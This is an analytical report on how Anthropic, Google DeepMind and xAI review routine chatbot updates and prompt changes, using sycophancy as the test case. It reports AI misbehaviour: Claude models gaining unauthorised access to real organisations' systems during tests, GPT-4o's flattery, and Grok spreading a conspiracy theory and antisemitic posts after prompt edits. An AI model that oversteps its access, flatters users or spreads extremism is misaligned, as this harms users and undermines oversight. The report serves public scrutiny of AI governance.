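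A model's behaviour can affect Anthropic's conclusions if it is alarming enough, but the incidents that did so were far more serious than excessive warmth. Axios reported that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests.

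Anthropic acknowledges that the policy leaves out other important risks and refers readers to its research on societal impacts and its Usage Policy. The Usage Policy governs what people do with Claude. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, brought together the rules against fake accounts and deceptive campaigns and clarified the requirements for using Claude in areas such as health and finance. A customer who used Claude to deceive people could break these rules, but they offer no obvious way to stop Anthropic from releasing a version of Claude that flatters its users.

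The officer can consider uncertain, qualitative evidence as well as test scores, at least for the risks that the policy covers. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. The policy has no category for a tester's complaint that Claude is too eager to please. Staff can report violations of the policy to the officer, but an unpleasant tone does not violate it.

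### Behaviour tests in Claude's system cards

Anthropic tests its models for sycophancy, but separately from the policy's thresholds. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included sycophancy in a broad alignment assessment, along with subjects such as deception and hidden goals. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, the company reported that the model was less sycophantic and less likely to encourage delusional thinking. By the end of 2025, Anthropic was also publishing results on how its models responded to users who talked about suicide or self-harm.

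These tests address the harms that OpenAI missed in April 2025 much more directly than a bioweapons evaluation does. Anthropic could also put their results before the chief executive and the officer if it considered sycophancy relevant to the risk of sabotage. Version 3.4 requires a Risk Report to include alignment evaluations for each model it covers, and Anthropic plans "systematic alignment assessments" of Claude's behaviour.

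The policy does not make anyone responsible for approving a model's results on sycophancy or user wellbeing, or set a score that would stop a release. The chief executive and the officer approve the Risk Report as an assessment of catastrophic risk, so their approval would not show that either had considered whether Claude flattered people too much. Someone at Anthropic presumably approves Claude's manner before each release, but an outsider cannot tell from the policy who that is or whether they can overrule the people who want to launch.

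OpenAI's public record has a similar gap, although its May 2025 promises on approving behaviour and blocking launches go further than anything in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic may have an equally strict internal process. Its early work on measuring sycophancy suggests it takes the problem seriously, but a company can test a behaviour carefully without deciding in advance how bad a result it will accept.

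The timing of system cards creates another gap. Anthropic promised cards for "significant new models" in its 2025 policy, and in the current one it says it publishes them with each new model release. A new system prompt is not a model release in the ordinary sense, and a small revision under an existing name might not be one either. If Anthropic made Claude warmer in one of these ways, it could run the sycophancy tests privately or skip them, and the policy would not require it to publish any results.

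### The argument over version 3

Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because of competition. Earlier versions committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. In version 3.4, Anthropic argues that this could backfire, because if a careful developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The company says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the measures it expects to take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry.

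Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the company as saying it had hoped other developers would introduce similar policies, which might then become industry standards or inform laws. Anthropic concluded that only some of these hopes had come true.

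Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the company had broken promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. He credited it with admitting the change in advance, but thought the change would make trust and coordination harder, both between AI companies and with governments. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes, argued that making specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals were better. In a second post under the same title, Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change the text whenever it likes, so in his view everything depends on trusting the company.

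*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, was more favourable. It welcomed the Risk Reports and the Roadmap for increasing transparency, though both still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. GovAI's researchers worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, they preferred honesty about constraints to retaining promises that a company would not keep.

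The dispute was still going on in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discussed a list of criticisms by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin objected that Anthropic had given up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and that a separate compliance framework it had written to supplement the policy contained no binding provisions on internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with examples of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos.

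These critics are mainly concerned with whether Anthropic would hold back a very dangerous model. The rewrite's effect on routine updates is more mixed. Under the old rule, an outsider who knew the date of the last full assessment could count six months from it, but only Anthropic can decide whether a model is "significantly more capable". However, the old rule allowed a company to ignore a small update until the six months were up, while the new one requires a Risk Report to cover the update if it is in use on the relevant date. The new system is probably better at covering small updates that stay in use, but it is worse at guaranteeing a fresh assessment of any particular model, because Anthropic can discuss many models together.

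Anthropic has also added some outside scrutiny. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, and about once a year a third party checks whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. Mowshowitz noted that METR had questioned the methodology of a Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low, so outside reviewers can publicly disagree with Anthropic's reasoning. They could do much less about a four-day update that never appeared in a report, and the procedural check would find no violation because Anthropic had no duty to include the update.

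## Google DeepMind's safety councils

Google DeepMind has a clearer rule for retrained models than OpenAI or Anthropic. Since April 2026, its policy has called for checking versions of its frontier models for new capabilities after a post-training run, even if nobody expects a jump in capability. But the check concerns severe risks, and an update that passes it does not have to go to either of the company's two safety councils. A separate launch forum approves model releases and is more likely than the councils to see a change in Gemini's tone.

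### The councils and the launch forums

Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes the two councils. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council. This internal group evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, its general rules for developing AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches human ability across most tasks). In an April post, Google DeepMind (2025) said the AGI Safety Council analyses these risks and recommends safety measures.

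Neither description mentions approving chatbot updates. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) attributes that kind of work to other groups. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Applications built on the models go through a separate system of expert risk reviews and several launch forums.

| Body | People Google names | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, co-chairs | Evaluates projects against the AI Principles and advises teams |
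| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, leader | Analyses extreme risks and recommends safety measures |
| Launch Review forum | None in the *Progress Report* | Approves releases of Google DeepMind's models |
| Application launch forums and expert risk reviews | None in the *Progress Report* | Review products built on the models |
| AGI Futures Council | Members of Google's senior management and Alphabet's board | Advises on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI |

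The Gemini app is an application, so a new persona or system prompt could go to one of the application forums. The *Progress Report* doesn't specify whether editing a prompt counts as launching an application, and it doesn't name anyone who approves Gemini's persona.

The launch reviews are at least broad enough to cover sycophancy. Google says it evaluates "a wide array of risks" before launching a model or product, and that its tests showed Gemini 3, a flagship model, had become less sycophantic. The *Progress Report* gives no score, however, and doesn't describe what would have happened if the result had been bad.

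### Which council works under the framework

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) named three bodies that might approve a response plan: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google-wide Trust & Compliance Council. Google draws up a response plan when a model's test results suggest it may soon reach a dangerous level of ability. The AGI Safety Council also had to periodically review how Google was carrying out the framework.

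Google removed the councils' names seven months later, in version 3.0 (September 2025). Since then, the text has referred only to "the appropriate governance function". The same people may well still do the work, but outsiders can no longer tell from the text which council does it.

Version 3.1, the April 2026 revision, adds a governance section of one short paragraph. In it, Google says it has allocated responsibilities across the organisation and has legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI, praised other parts of the revision but criticised this section for leaving out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. Those details would also matter most to a tester who disliked an update.

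### From fixed intervals to a judgement

In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models every time effective compute rose sixfold and for every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It estimated that a sixfold rise would make a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. Staff would design the tests to warn them while a model was still at least one testing interval away from a dangerous threshold, so that it could not cross the threshold unnoticed between tests.

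Google's rule allowed a larger gain in compute than Anthropic's fourfold limit, but a shorter wait than Anthropic's six months. The critical post *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* pointed out that Google's interval was also only an aim, not a commitment.

Google dropped both numbers in version 2.0. Instead, it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional increase in capability. A slightly improved chatbot would almost certainly not have qualified as exceptional, and people outside Google could not tell when the next regular evaluation was due.

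Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was the first to deal separately with later versions of an existing model. Google would assess a new frontier model before or at its first release outside the company. It would repeat the assessment for a later version if that version had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This obligation ended when Google retired the model or deployed a more capable one.

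Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets out two steps for later versions:

- After a post-training run, staff carry out a "material capability change assessment" on various checkpoints, which are saved states of the model. They consider the model's origin, size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its results on general benchmarks. They may also run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests.
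- If the model has materially improved, and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, staff carry out a full "critical capability assessment".

The first step makes version 3.1 better suited to routine updates than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because Google routinely checks for a rise in capability. Like Anthropic in 2025, Google compares each new version with the last fully assessed one, so the comparison includes small gains accumulated over several versions. But the phrase "various checkpoints" doesn't quite commit Google to checking every version that users receive.

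The second step is looser than it was. Under version 3.0, a material increase in performance was enough to require another assessment. Now Google must also believe that the increase could undermine its earlier reasoning. A version could therefore be much better at, say, translation without needing new tests for weapons risks, which seems sensible. The drawback is that the decision depends on two judgements by Google's own staff, whereas in 2024 it depended partly on a schedule. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers across the industry keep discretion at key decision points, which limits what outsiders can scrutinise.

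Unlike Anthropic, Google defines "model". It treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Marketing names therefore matter less than they might under OpenAI's rules, since Google can't make an old model count as new, or a new one count as old, just by renaming it.

### When a safety case goes to review

A full assessment compares the model with Google's Critical Capability Levels, which are capability thresholds for severe harm. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. If a model reaches neither, Google deems its risk acceptable, and the framework requires no further approval.

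If a model reaches a critical level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the protections have made the risk acceptable. The "appropriate governance function" reviews it before any release outside Google. For a tracked level, the same function reviews an assessment of the remaining risk instead of a safety case. After release, it reviews any material changes to a safety case.

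This is the part of the framework that clearly gives a senior body the power to stop a release, but few updates reach that review. On 26 August 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, then its most generally capable models, had reached none of the tracked or critical levels. An update to either model could have skipped the review if it also stayed below those levels.

### Harmful manipulation

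Google added a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The level covers models whose manipulative abilities someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially (Google DeepMind, 2025). The change would have to occur in "identified high stakes contexts" during interactions with the model and lead to additional harm on a severe scale.

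The definition's reference to the course of interactions fits sycophancy rather well, but the rest fits badly. Google lists manipulation under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's abilities to cause harm, and nobody was deliberately using GPT-4o's flattery to harm people in April 2025. Excessive praise for business ideas also would not amount to severe harm in a high-stakes context, though a chatbot that talked large numbers of people out of medical treatment would come closer.

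Google calls the manipulation level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially. In version 3.1, the new, lower tier of tracked levels covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and the risk of a model undermining human control, but not a model's manipulation of the people who talk to it. This tier might have suited a chatbot that harms a moderate number of users. Google may add more tracked levels later.

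### The warmer update under Google's rules

Under the 2024 version, the warmer update from the test case would not have been due for evaluation. Its 1.2-fold rise in effective compute was far below the sixfold threshold, and 60 days is less than three months. If every later update added another 20%, the total increase would not pass sixfold until the tenth update. The three-month interval was much more useful because, with an update every 60 days, an evaluation would have been due before the second update.

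Version 3.1 no longer takes the 60 days into account, but it does consider the post-training. Staff would probably compare the warmer version with the last one they had fully assessed and find a modest gain. Google has not defined "material" numerically, but a 20% rise in effective compute is unlikely to undermine an earlier finding that the model cannot help build a weapon. The update would then not need a full assessment, and the framework would not require any council to consider it.

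This process would do little to help the two testers. General benchmarks don't measure whether a chatbot feels too eager. In version 3.0, Google listed "model behavior" among the subjects of its capability evaluations, but it used the results to decide whether a risk assessment was necessary, and it dropped the list in version 3.1. The Launch Review forum would be more likely to help the testers if Google treats the update as a model release and the forum hears from people like them, but the *Progress Report* doesn't establish whether either is the case.

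If Google made Gemini warmer by editing its system prompt, there would be no post-training run and so nothing to trigger the capability check. However, Google counts "conditional system instructions" among its protections against harmful output. If a model had reached a critical level and its safety case relied on such instructions, a prompt edit that weakened them could be a material change and go back for review. Adding a few friendly sentences would not normally affect those protections.

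### What the model cards show

Google's model cards make it possible to see which versions received their own severe-risk tests and which relied on another model's results.

Google DeepMind evaluated Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when the model was still labelled a preview, and published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*. In the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, the company relied on those results for the smaller, faster Flash model, reasoning that Flash was less capable and therefore unlikely to reach a level that Pro had not. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* card likewise refers to an evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

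Google can assess a specialised version by comparing it with a more distantly related model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) covers translation and transcription models based on Gemini 3 Pro. An earlier *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* compared the translation model with Gemini 3.1 Pro in its "Deep Think" mode. By August, Google had compared all three audio models with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash and found no meaningful new capabilities relevant to its thresholds.

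| Version | Basis for the severe-risk judgement |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | Its own evaluation, with a separate report |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro's results |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Its own evaluation |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | The card cites Gemini 3.1 Pro's evaluation |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio | Comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro and, later, Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Its own evaluation |

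Google relied on a larger related model's results for one Flash model but evaluated another directly when it was among the company's most capable, so the Flash label alone doesn't determine whether a model gets its own evaluation. Using a larger model's results is reasonable for weapons and hacking risks, because if a stronger model can't give dangerous help, a weaker one from the same family probably can't either.

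That inference does not hold for tone, because a less capable model can easily be more sycophantic than a stronger one. Google has to test the version of Flash it is about to release to find out whether it flatters people.

Google DeepMind does test individual versions for other kinds of behaviour. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro* card compares that model with Gemini 3 Pro on five automated measures, including compliance with content policies and unjustified refusals. None moved by more than 0.33%, and Google called the results consistent with the original assessment. The "tone" measure covers only whether the model keeps an objective tone when it refuses a request. A chatbot that praised every idea would rarely refuse anything, so its flattery would hardly affect the score. The same measure rose by 8.9% in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*.

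### Assurance evaluations

People who did not build the model run some of Google's tests. Google has called these "assurance evaluations". In the February 2025 framework, the term meant tests of whether the safeguards on a dangerous model would hold. The Gemini 2.5 technical report used it more broadly, for tests that staff outside the development team run at arm's length to inform release decisions. Version 3.0 of the framework replaced the term with "testing" and gave automated evaluations and red teaming as examples.

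The newer model cards describe the same arrangement. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, specialists from outside the development team manually tried to make the model misbehave and gave the model team their high-level findings. The specialists also looked for problems beyond Google's strict content policies and found no "egregious concerns". This is probably the closest published equivalent to OpenAI's vibe check, since people explore the model's behaviour without a fixed list of violations. But red teamers are looking for serious failures, and they might not consider a slightly ingratiating manner egregious.

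Flash-Lite also had to meet launch thresholds for child safety that expert teams set in advance. Google is therefore willing to make the release of even one of its smaller models depend on ordinary behaviour, and it could do the same for sycophancy.

The August 2026 audio card says that specialists tested the model but not who considered their findings. It states that ethics and safety reviews took place before release and that evaluations helped "inform decision-making", but it doesn't mention the Responsibility and Safety Council, the AGI Safety Council or the Launch Review forum.

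A revised model does not necessarily get a new card. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google may update a card with new evaluations as it improves or revises the model. This would be a sensible way to report a routine update if Google did so promptly and marked the changes.

### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

An earlier dispute shows that what Google calls a release can affect when it publishes a model card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 without one. TechCrunch reported in early April that Tulsee Doshi, a product leader for Gemini, had explained the absence by calling the release experimental. She said Google wanted feedback before a full launch, had already tested the model's safety, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. The card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

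Google's position had some logic, because an experimental model may change before its final version, which could soon make a full report out of date. But users faced any risks the model had from the first day, regardless of its label. Critics also pointed out that Google had promised governments it would publish safety information about its important models.

The experimental label could also have affected whether a model needed safety approval before release. The version of the framework then in force required a governance body to approve a safety case before "general availability", which Google defined as public deployment intended for production use without significant restrictions. Google DeepMind (2025) presented this approval as a condition of release when it announced that version. If an experimental model had reached a critical level, Google could have argued that the condition did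 not yet apply to it.

Google has since closed most of this gap. Version 3.0 extended the safety case review to all external deployments. Version 3.1 allows Google to skip a full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. A model open to the public would not fit that description. Google also did better with Gemini 3 Pro, when it tested the preview and published the framework report with the launch.

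The same argument could still arise over updates, because a company that doesn't regard a public experiment as a proper launch may not regard a change to its chatbot's personality as one either.

### The responsibility team leaves DeepMind

Google reorganised DeepMind in the summer of 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reported in August that Koray Kavukcuoglu would go from chief technology officer to senior vice president of the division. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would move in early September from DeepMind to Google's global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy.

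*Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Google is moving its AI risk assessment team out of DeepMind. It says the team assesses Gemini for chemical, biological, nuclear and other risks. DIGITIMES described concerns inside Google that the move could make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

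The move could also help, because the evaluators will no longer belong to the division that builds Gemini and wants to release it. But they will work alongside people whose job is to defend Google's interests with governments, and they may find it harder to learn about a model while developers can still change it. The second problem would be worse for routine updates than for flagships, because the evaluators will certainly hear about a new flagship but may not hear about a friendlier version of Flash until it is already in the app.

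## System-prompt changes at xAI and Anthropic

A developer can change a chatbot's behaviour drastically without training a new model. Changes to the instructions and code around xAI's chatbot, Grok, made it promote a racist conspiracy theory in May 2025 and post antisemitic messages that July. At Anthropic, faulty software, settings and instructions made Claude noticeably worse in 2025 and again in 2026. Both companies treated these incidents as engineering failures and promised better checks and more openness. Neither described a role for a senior safety body.

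### Grok's "white genocide" replies

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and Grok replies publicly to people on X, the social network that Musk also owns. In February 2025, several X users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI allowed them to see. It told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed a former OpenAI employee and said the company had reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out. In his view, "the system is working as it should". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, quotes a deleted post in which Babuschkin said that the employee had acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". One person could apparently rewrite a public chatbot's instructions alone, and it took strangers to notice.

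A much worse incident followed on 14 May 2025, when someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Gizmodo quotes xAI's statement that this "unauthorized modification" directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the incident lasted several hours.

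xAI already had a rule that should have prevented the edit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". In code review, a colleague reads a proposed change before it takes effect. If an employee could bypass the review, either the software did not enforce the rule or the employee had enough access to override it.

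xAI did not identify the person, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that it also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. That matters for judging the remedy. A technical lock would stop a junior employee from acting alone, but it might not stop someone senior enough to tell the reviewer to approve the change. The Decoder (2025) reported another uncertainty: Grok had also questioned the Holocaust death toll, and xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

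xAI promised additional checks so that employees could not change Grok's system prompt without review. According to IT-Online, it also promised to publish the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok".

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Less than eight weeks later, Grok failed again, this time because of a change to the software that feeds it instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that it had updated "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update unexpectedly returned instructions that xAI no longer intended to use to the bot's prompt. In the apology reprinted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company stressed that the cause was independent of the underlying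 language model.

The update was live for 16 hours, so it would have ended at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI said it noticed the bad replies that morning and began investigating immediately, so the bot kept running for at least three hours after staff knew something was wrong.

To find the cause, staff ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see how Grok's behaviour changed. They blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", the second instructed it to understand a post's tone and reflect it in the reply, and the third instructed it to answer like a human and "keep it engaging". Together, these lines encouraged Grok to answer extremist posts with extremist replies.

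A reviewer could have read the second and third lines without alarm, since a product team might ask for something similar to make a chatbot friendlier. The reviewer may not even have seen them, because the lines were already in xAI's code and the July update only put them back into use. xAI did not accuse anyone of bypassing review this time. Presumably it either reviewed the update and missed the effect or did not require a system-prompt review for upstream code.

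xAI responded by deleting the old code, restructuring the system and promising to publish the bot's new prompt.

### Whether xAI kept its promises

For a while, xAI kept its promise to publish its prompts. Later in July, it found that Grok 4, its newest model, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when a user asked what it thought. The company changed the prompt to require independent analysis and posted the edit on GitHub, where Willison could link to the exact line.

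But the published prompts were incomplete from early on. Willison could not find the line about political correctness, which xAI had blamed for the July posts, anywhere in the public history. He concluded that the company was uploading prompts by hand and recommended publishing each one automatically when it went into use. *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, records that the instructions for several Grok personas leaked in August.

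xAI appears to have stopped publishing changes to Grok's prompts by 2026. On 23 September 2026, its list of GitHub projects showed that the prompts were last updated on 18 November 2025. Three other projects on the list had been updated that September, so xAI was still using GitHub. Nobody may have edited Grok's prompts for ten months, but given how often developers revise them, xAI much more likely stopped publishing the edits.

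Outside observers' descriptions changed accordingly. In May 2025, a report reproduced in TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* named xAI and Anthropic as two of the few major AI companies that had published their prompts. In April 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. That is slightly unfair to xAI, whose old prompts were still online, but outdated prompts are little help in checking the current chatbot.

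xAI did publish the prompts for a different product, the coding tool Grok Build, when it released the tool's code in July 2026. It put everything online in a single upload, which Willison (2026) regretted because it left no history of earlier edits.

Nobody outside xAI can easily verify the other main promise, that employees can no longer change a prompt without review. The July incident doesn't show that xAI broke this promise, because the fault arose in a different way. xAI has published no description of the new checks.

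### Who reviews prompts under xAI's framework

None of the four versions of xAI's safety framework names a body that reviews prompt changes. The company relies on "risk owners", individuals responsible for reducing particular risks. xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (20 February 2025) gave three examples of areas that would have an owner: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. It did not suggest an owner for what Grok says in public.

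xAI had planned to update the draft within three months but took six. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) appeared on 20 August, after both incidents, and mentions neither. xAI stated in it that its models did not show high levels of "concerning propensities" in real use. The company was referring to tendencies such as deception and sycophancy, so it may not have thought of the July posts as an example. Yet a bot that adopts the views of whoever it is replying to is behaving rather sycophantically.

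The August framework goes further on sycophancy than some larger rivals' frameworks. xAI lists it as a tendency that could make a model harder to control, and measures it with a method that Anthropic introduced. But the only score in this area that can hold back a release comes from MASK, a test of lying that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The model must be dishonest less than half the time. xAI planned to add further thresholds but has not published one for sycophancy.

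The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025), also made risk owners responsible for periodic audits. It describes reviews before deployment that cover test scores and how well protections work, but does not specify who carries them out.

The latest version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June. xAI now assesses its frontier models in full at least once a year. In between, it "may" run smaller evaluations after certain events, including the release of an updated model, a serious incident or a change in how it uses the model that materially increases risk. Releasing a version of Grok retrained to be warmer would count as a model update, but xAI wouldn't have to evaluate it. Editing the prompt for the same purpose would probably not count as any of these events. An incident like July's could prompt an evaluation,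 but only after the harm had occurred.

This gap is odd because xAI treats the system prompt as a safety measure. It uses prompts to tell Grok to refuse dangerous requests, and its 2025 frameworks also described using them to tell Grok not to deceive people. An edit could therefore weaken a protection the framework depends on. xAI promises ongoing legal and compliance reviews but does not say whether they cover such edits.

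xAI instead emphasises monitoring Grok in use. It argued in 2025 that staff can observe problems and respond quickly because the bot replies in public. The July case partly supports this, since staff noticed the problem the next morning, but people on X had already seen the posts by then.

### Anthropic's published prompts

Anthropic's archive of system prompts for its Claude apps goes back to July 2024. Outsiders can use it to check what the company tells the chatbot to do, but they can see only the instructions Anthropic chooses to publish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Willison used the archive to write detailed notes on how the prompt differed from that of Opus 4.6. He first had to split the page into separate files with artificial dates so that standard software could show the changes.

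The archive doesn't record who approved an edit or how staff tested it. It also covers the chat apps, not Claude Code, the coding tool where Anthropic's best-documented prompt failure happened. The main evidence of how the company checks changes comes from two postmortems, detailed public accounts of what went wrong and why.

### The bugs of August 2025

The first of these accounts, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), concerns faults in the systems that run Claude rather than an intentional change to its behaviour.

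On 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version with a longer memory. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic between servers sharply increased the share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Users whose first request went to the wrong server were likely to have their next ones go there too, so the problem affected some users much more than others.

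Two more faults appeared in late August. A configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other fault appeared when Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround. Claude writes by repeatedly choosing from the most probable next words, and the workaround was for a bug that sometimes dropped the most probable one. The engineers thought they had fixed the cause, but removing the workaround exposed a deeper bug.

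Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, and releases them to small "canary" groups first. These checks missed the decline. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the errors barely affected its scores, which were also noisy. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to the conversations where the errors occurred.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late that month. Willison observed in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, so some scepticism was reasonable. But when complaints surged on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with the traffic adjustment it had made that day. Its incident log, *Model output quality*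 (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a test for unexpected characters.

### The Claude Code decline of 2026

Six months later, users were complaining again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes confusing symptoms that varied with when people used the tool and which features they used. Anthropic eventually traced them to three separate changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

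| Change | Dates in effect | Checks before release | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly less intelligent but much faster answers | Users complained |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Several code reviews, automated tests and use by staff | Users' reports led to an investigation |
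| A prompt line asking for brevity | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of internal testing | Staff ran broader tests during the investigation |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately. Claude Code sometimes reasoned for so long that it seemed to have frozen, so the company lowered the default effort from high to medium and explained this to users in the tool. The tests had measured the trade-off correctly, but Anthropic wrongly judged that users would accept it. When they complained, the company first made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium. Anthropic restored the higher default after 34 days and later called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff".

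The second was a programming error. Claude keeps a record of its earlier reasoning during a session, and Anthropic wanted to delete old parts of that record once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, the software kept deleting them at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive because it no longer had the reasons for its earlier steps. Two unrelated internal experiments made the fault hard to reproduce, and staff took more than a week to find the cause.

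The prompt line told Claude, among other things, to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". Anthropic wanted shorter output from Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. Weeks of testing showed no decline, and the company released the line with the new model. Staff later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop.

Complaints led Anthropic to all three faults, but slowly. The company began investigating in early March and once again had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation. The continuous evaluations it had promised in September probably would not have helped much, because they covered the systems that serve the model, and the new faults were in a product built on it. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD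 had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Others said they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses to their complaints.

The new controls are the most specific that either company has published for prompt changes. Anthropic promised to:

- run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every system prompt change to Claude Code
- keep testing the effect of individual lines
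- use new software that makes prompt changes easier to review and audit
- introduce any change that might reduce intelligence gradually, with broader tests and a "soak period", a waiting time in which faults can emerge
- have more staff use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public

This is a serious response, and it makes routine the line-by-line testing that both companies had used to diagnose a failure. But Anthropic promises to test every prompt change only for Claude Code, not for the chat apps, where a change of tone would matter more. The extra precautions for risky changes also apply only to changes that might make Claude less intelligent, so a line that made it more flattering would not obviously qualify.

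Anthropic does not mention its Responsible Scaling Officer or any other senior reviewer in its account of either episode. The faults made Claude less useful but did not raise the catastrophic risks that the officer assesses.

### What each control can catch

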